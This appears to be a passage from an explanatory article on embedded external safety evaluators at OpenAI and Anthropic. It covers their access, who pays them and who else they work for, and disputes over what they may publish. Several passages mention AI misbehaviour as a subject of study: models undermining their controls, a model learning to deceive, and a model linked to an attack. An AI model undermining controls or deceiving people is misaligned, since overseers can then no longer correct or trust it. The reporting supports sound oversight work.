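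Apollo Research's assignment is the closest to red teaming in the usual sense. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions its team will examine: whether training rewards a model for undermining its controls, whether tests can provoke it to do so, whether it has done so while employees were using it, and whether its written reasoning would reveal that behavior. An ordinary test before release could address the second question but would provide little evidence on the first and third, which require records that only the developer has.

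### How much the evaluators can see

OpenAI's four agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If OpenAI refuses, Transluce can complain to the company's executives and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assessment would be narrower.

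Critics were particularly concerned about access to staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. Apollo Research can speak freely only to people on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches its team, it must involve the company before having a substantive conversation.

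The people who know about a problem may not be on the list. An employee who thinks a safety test is misleading would have to say so with the company's knowledge, which could discourage conversations an investigator needs. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

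Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI also criticised the terms, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Mikita Balesni, saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The three lost their jobs for allegedly sharing information improperly during outside safety work, so they have a personal stake in the dispute, but they also know from the inside how such work operates.

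thezvi still welcomed the agreements, because the four groups are credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to accept these particular investigations. The post also identifies a gap that better access alone would not fill. None of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments.

### Who pays, and who else they work for

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Anthropic says the work is too urgent to wait for another arrangement, but that a shared fund or governments should pay for it in the long run. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

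Accenture also has a commercial reason to want Anthropic to succeed. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group to help large organisations adopt Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained on it. On the day Anthropic named its evaluator, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that independent evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture does not meet the first condition. A harsh report could damage a product that Accenture is helping to sell, though this does not show that its evaluators will be lenient.

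The non-profit evaluators have weaker financial ties. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing costs, equipment and workspace. METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for assessing risks, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models.

METR has acknowledged that this free access gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a research centre with some of their employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that some overlap is hard to avoid, because people with the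 necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers.

Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, although ITPro reports that Goodfire will also publish them. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not treat it as an audit.

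### The argument over publication

The companies have a serious case for keeping some findings confidential. An embedded evaluator may learn how a competitor could build a similar model, and could take that knowledge to their next job. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described two precautions under discussion. Employees might observe the evaluators, and an evaluator embedded at one company might be barred from working at another at the same time.

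Outside testing can cause security problems. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, a company that tests its models' hacking skills, had misconfigured a test environment and given the models access to the public internet. Having evaluators work on the developer's premises may reduce that risk, although OpenAI's own environment had failed in July.

Evaluators do not dispute that companies have secrets to protect, but they may need the same information to judge a risk. For example, a description of what a model was rewarded for in training could be valuable to a competitor but also explain why the model learned to deceive people. If the company removes it, readers see the conclusion without the evidence. A ban on working at two companies would be a serious restriction in a field with only a few dozen organisations, and could prevent embedded evaluators from making comparisons like METR's across four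 developers.

On 5 October, according to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, weeks after both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports and only removed confidential information.

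Under the November agreements, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can then tell readers how the missing material affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it, for example that a monitor was off for a week, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research may report the refusal and how that limits its conclusions.

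Transluce controls the text of its report, apart from similar redactions, and will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. But it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those results will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee in an unredacted version of the report. The public would therefore not learn of it if Transluce found a serious problem in a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

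Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with an assessment lasting about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover more models and, for the first time in their work together, how OpenAI's alignment test results affect its decisions to release a model.
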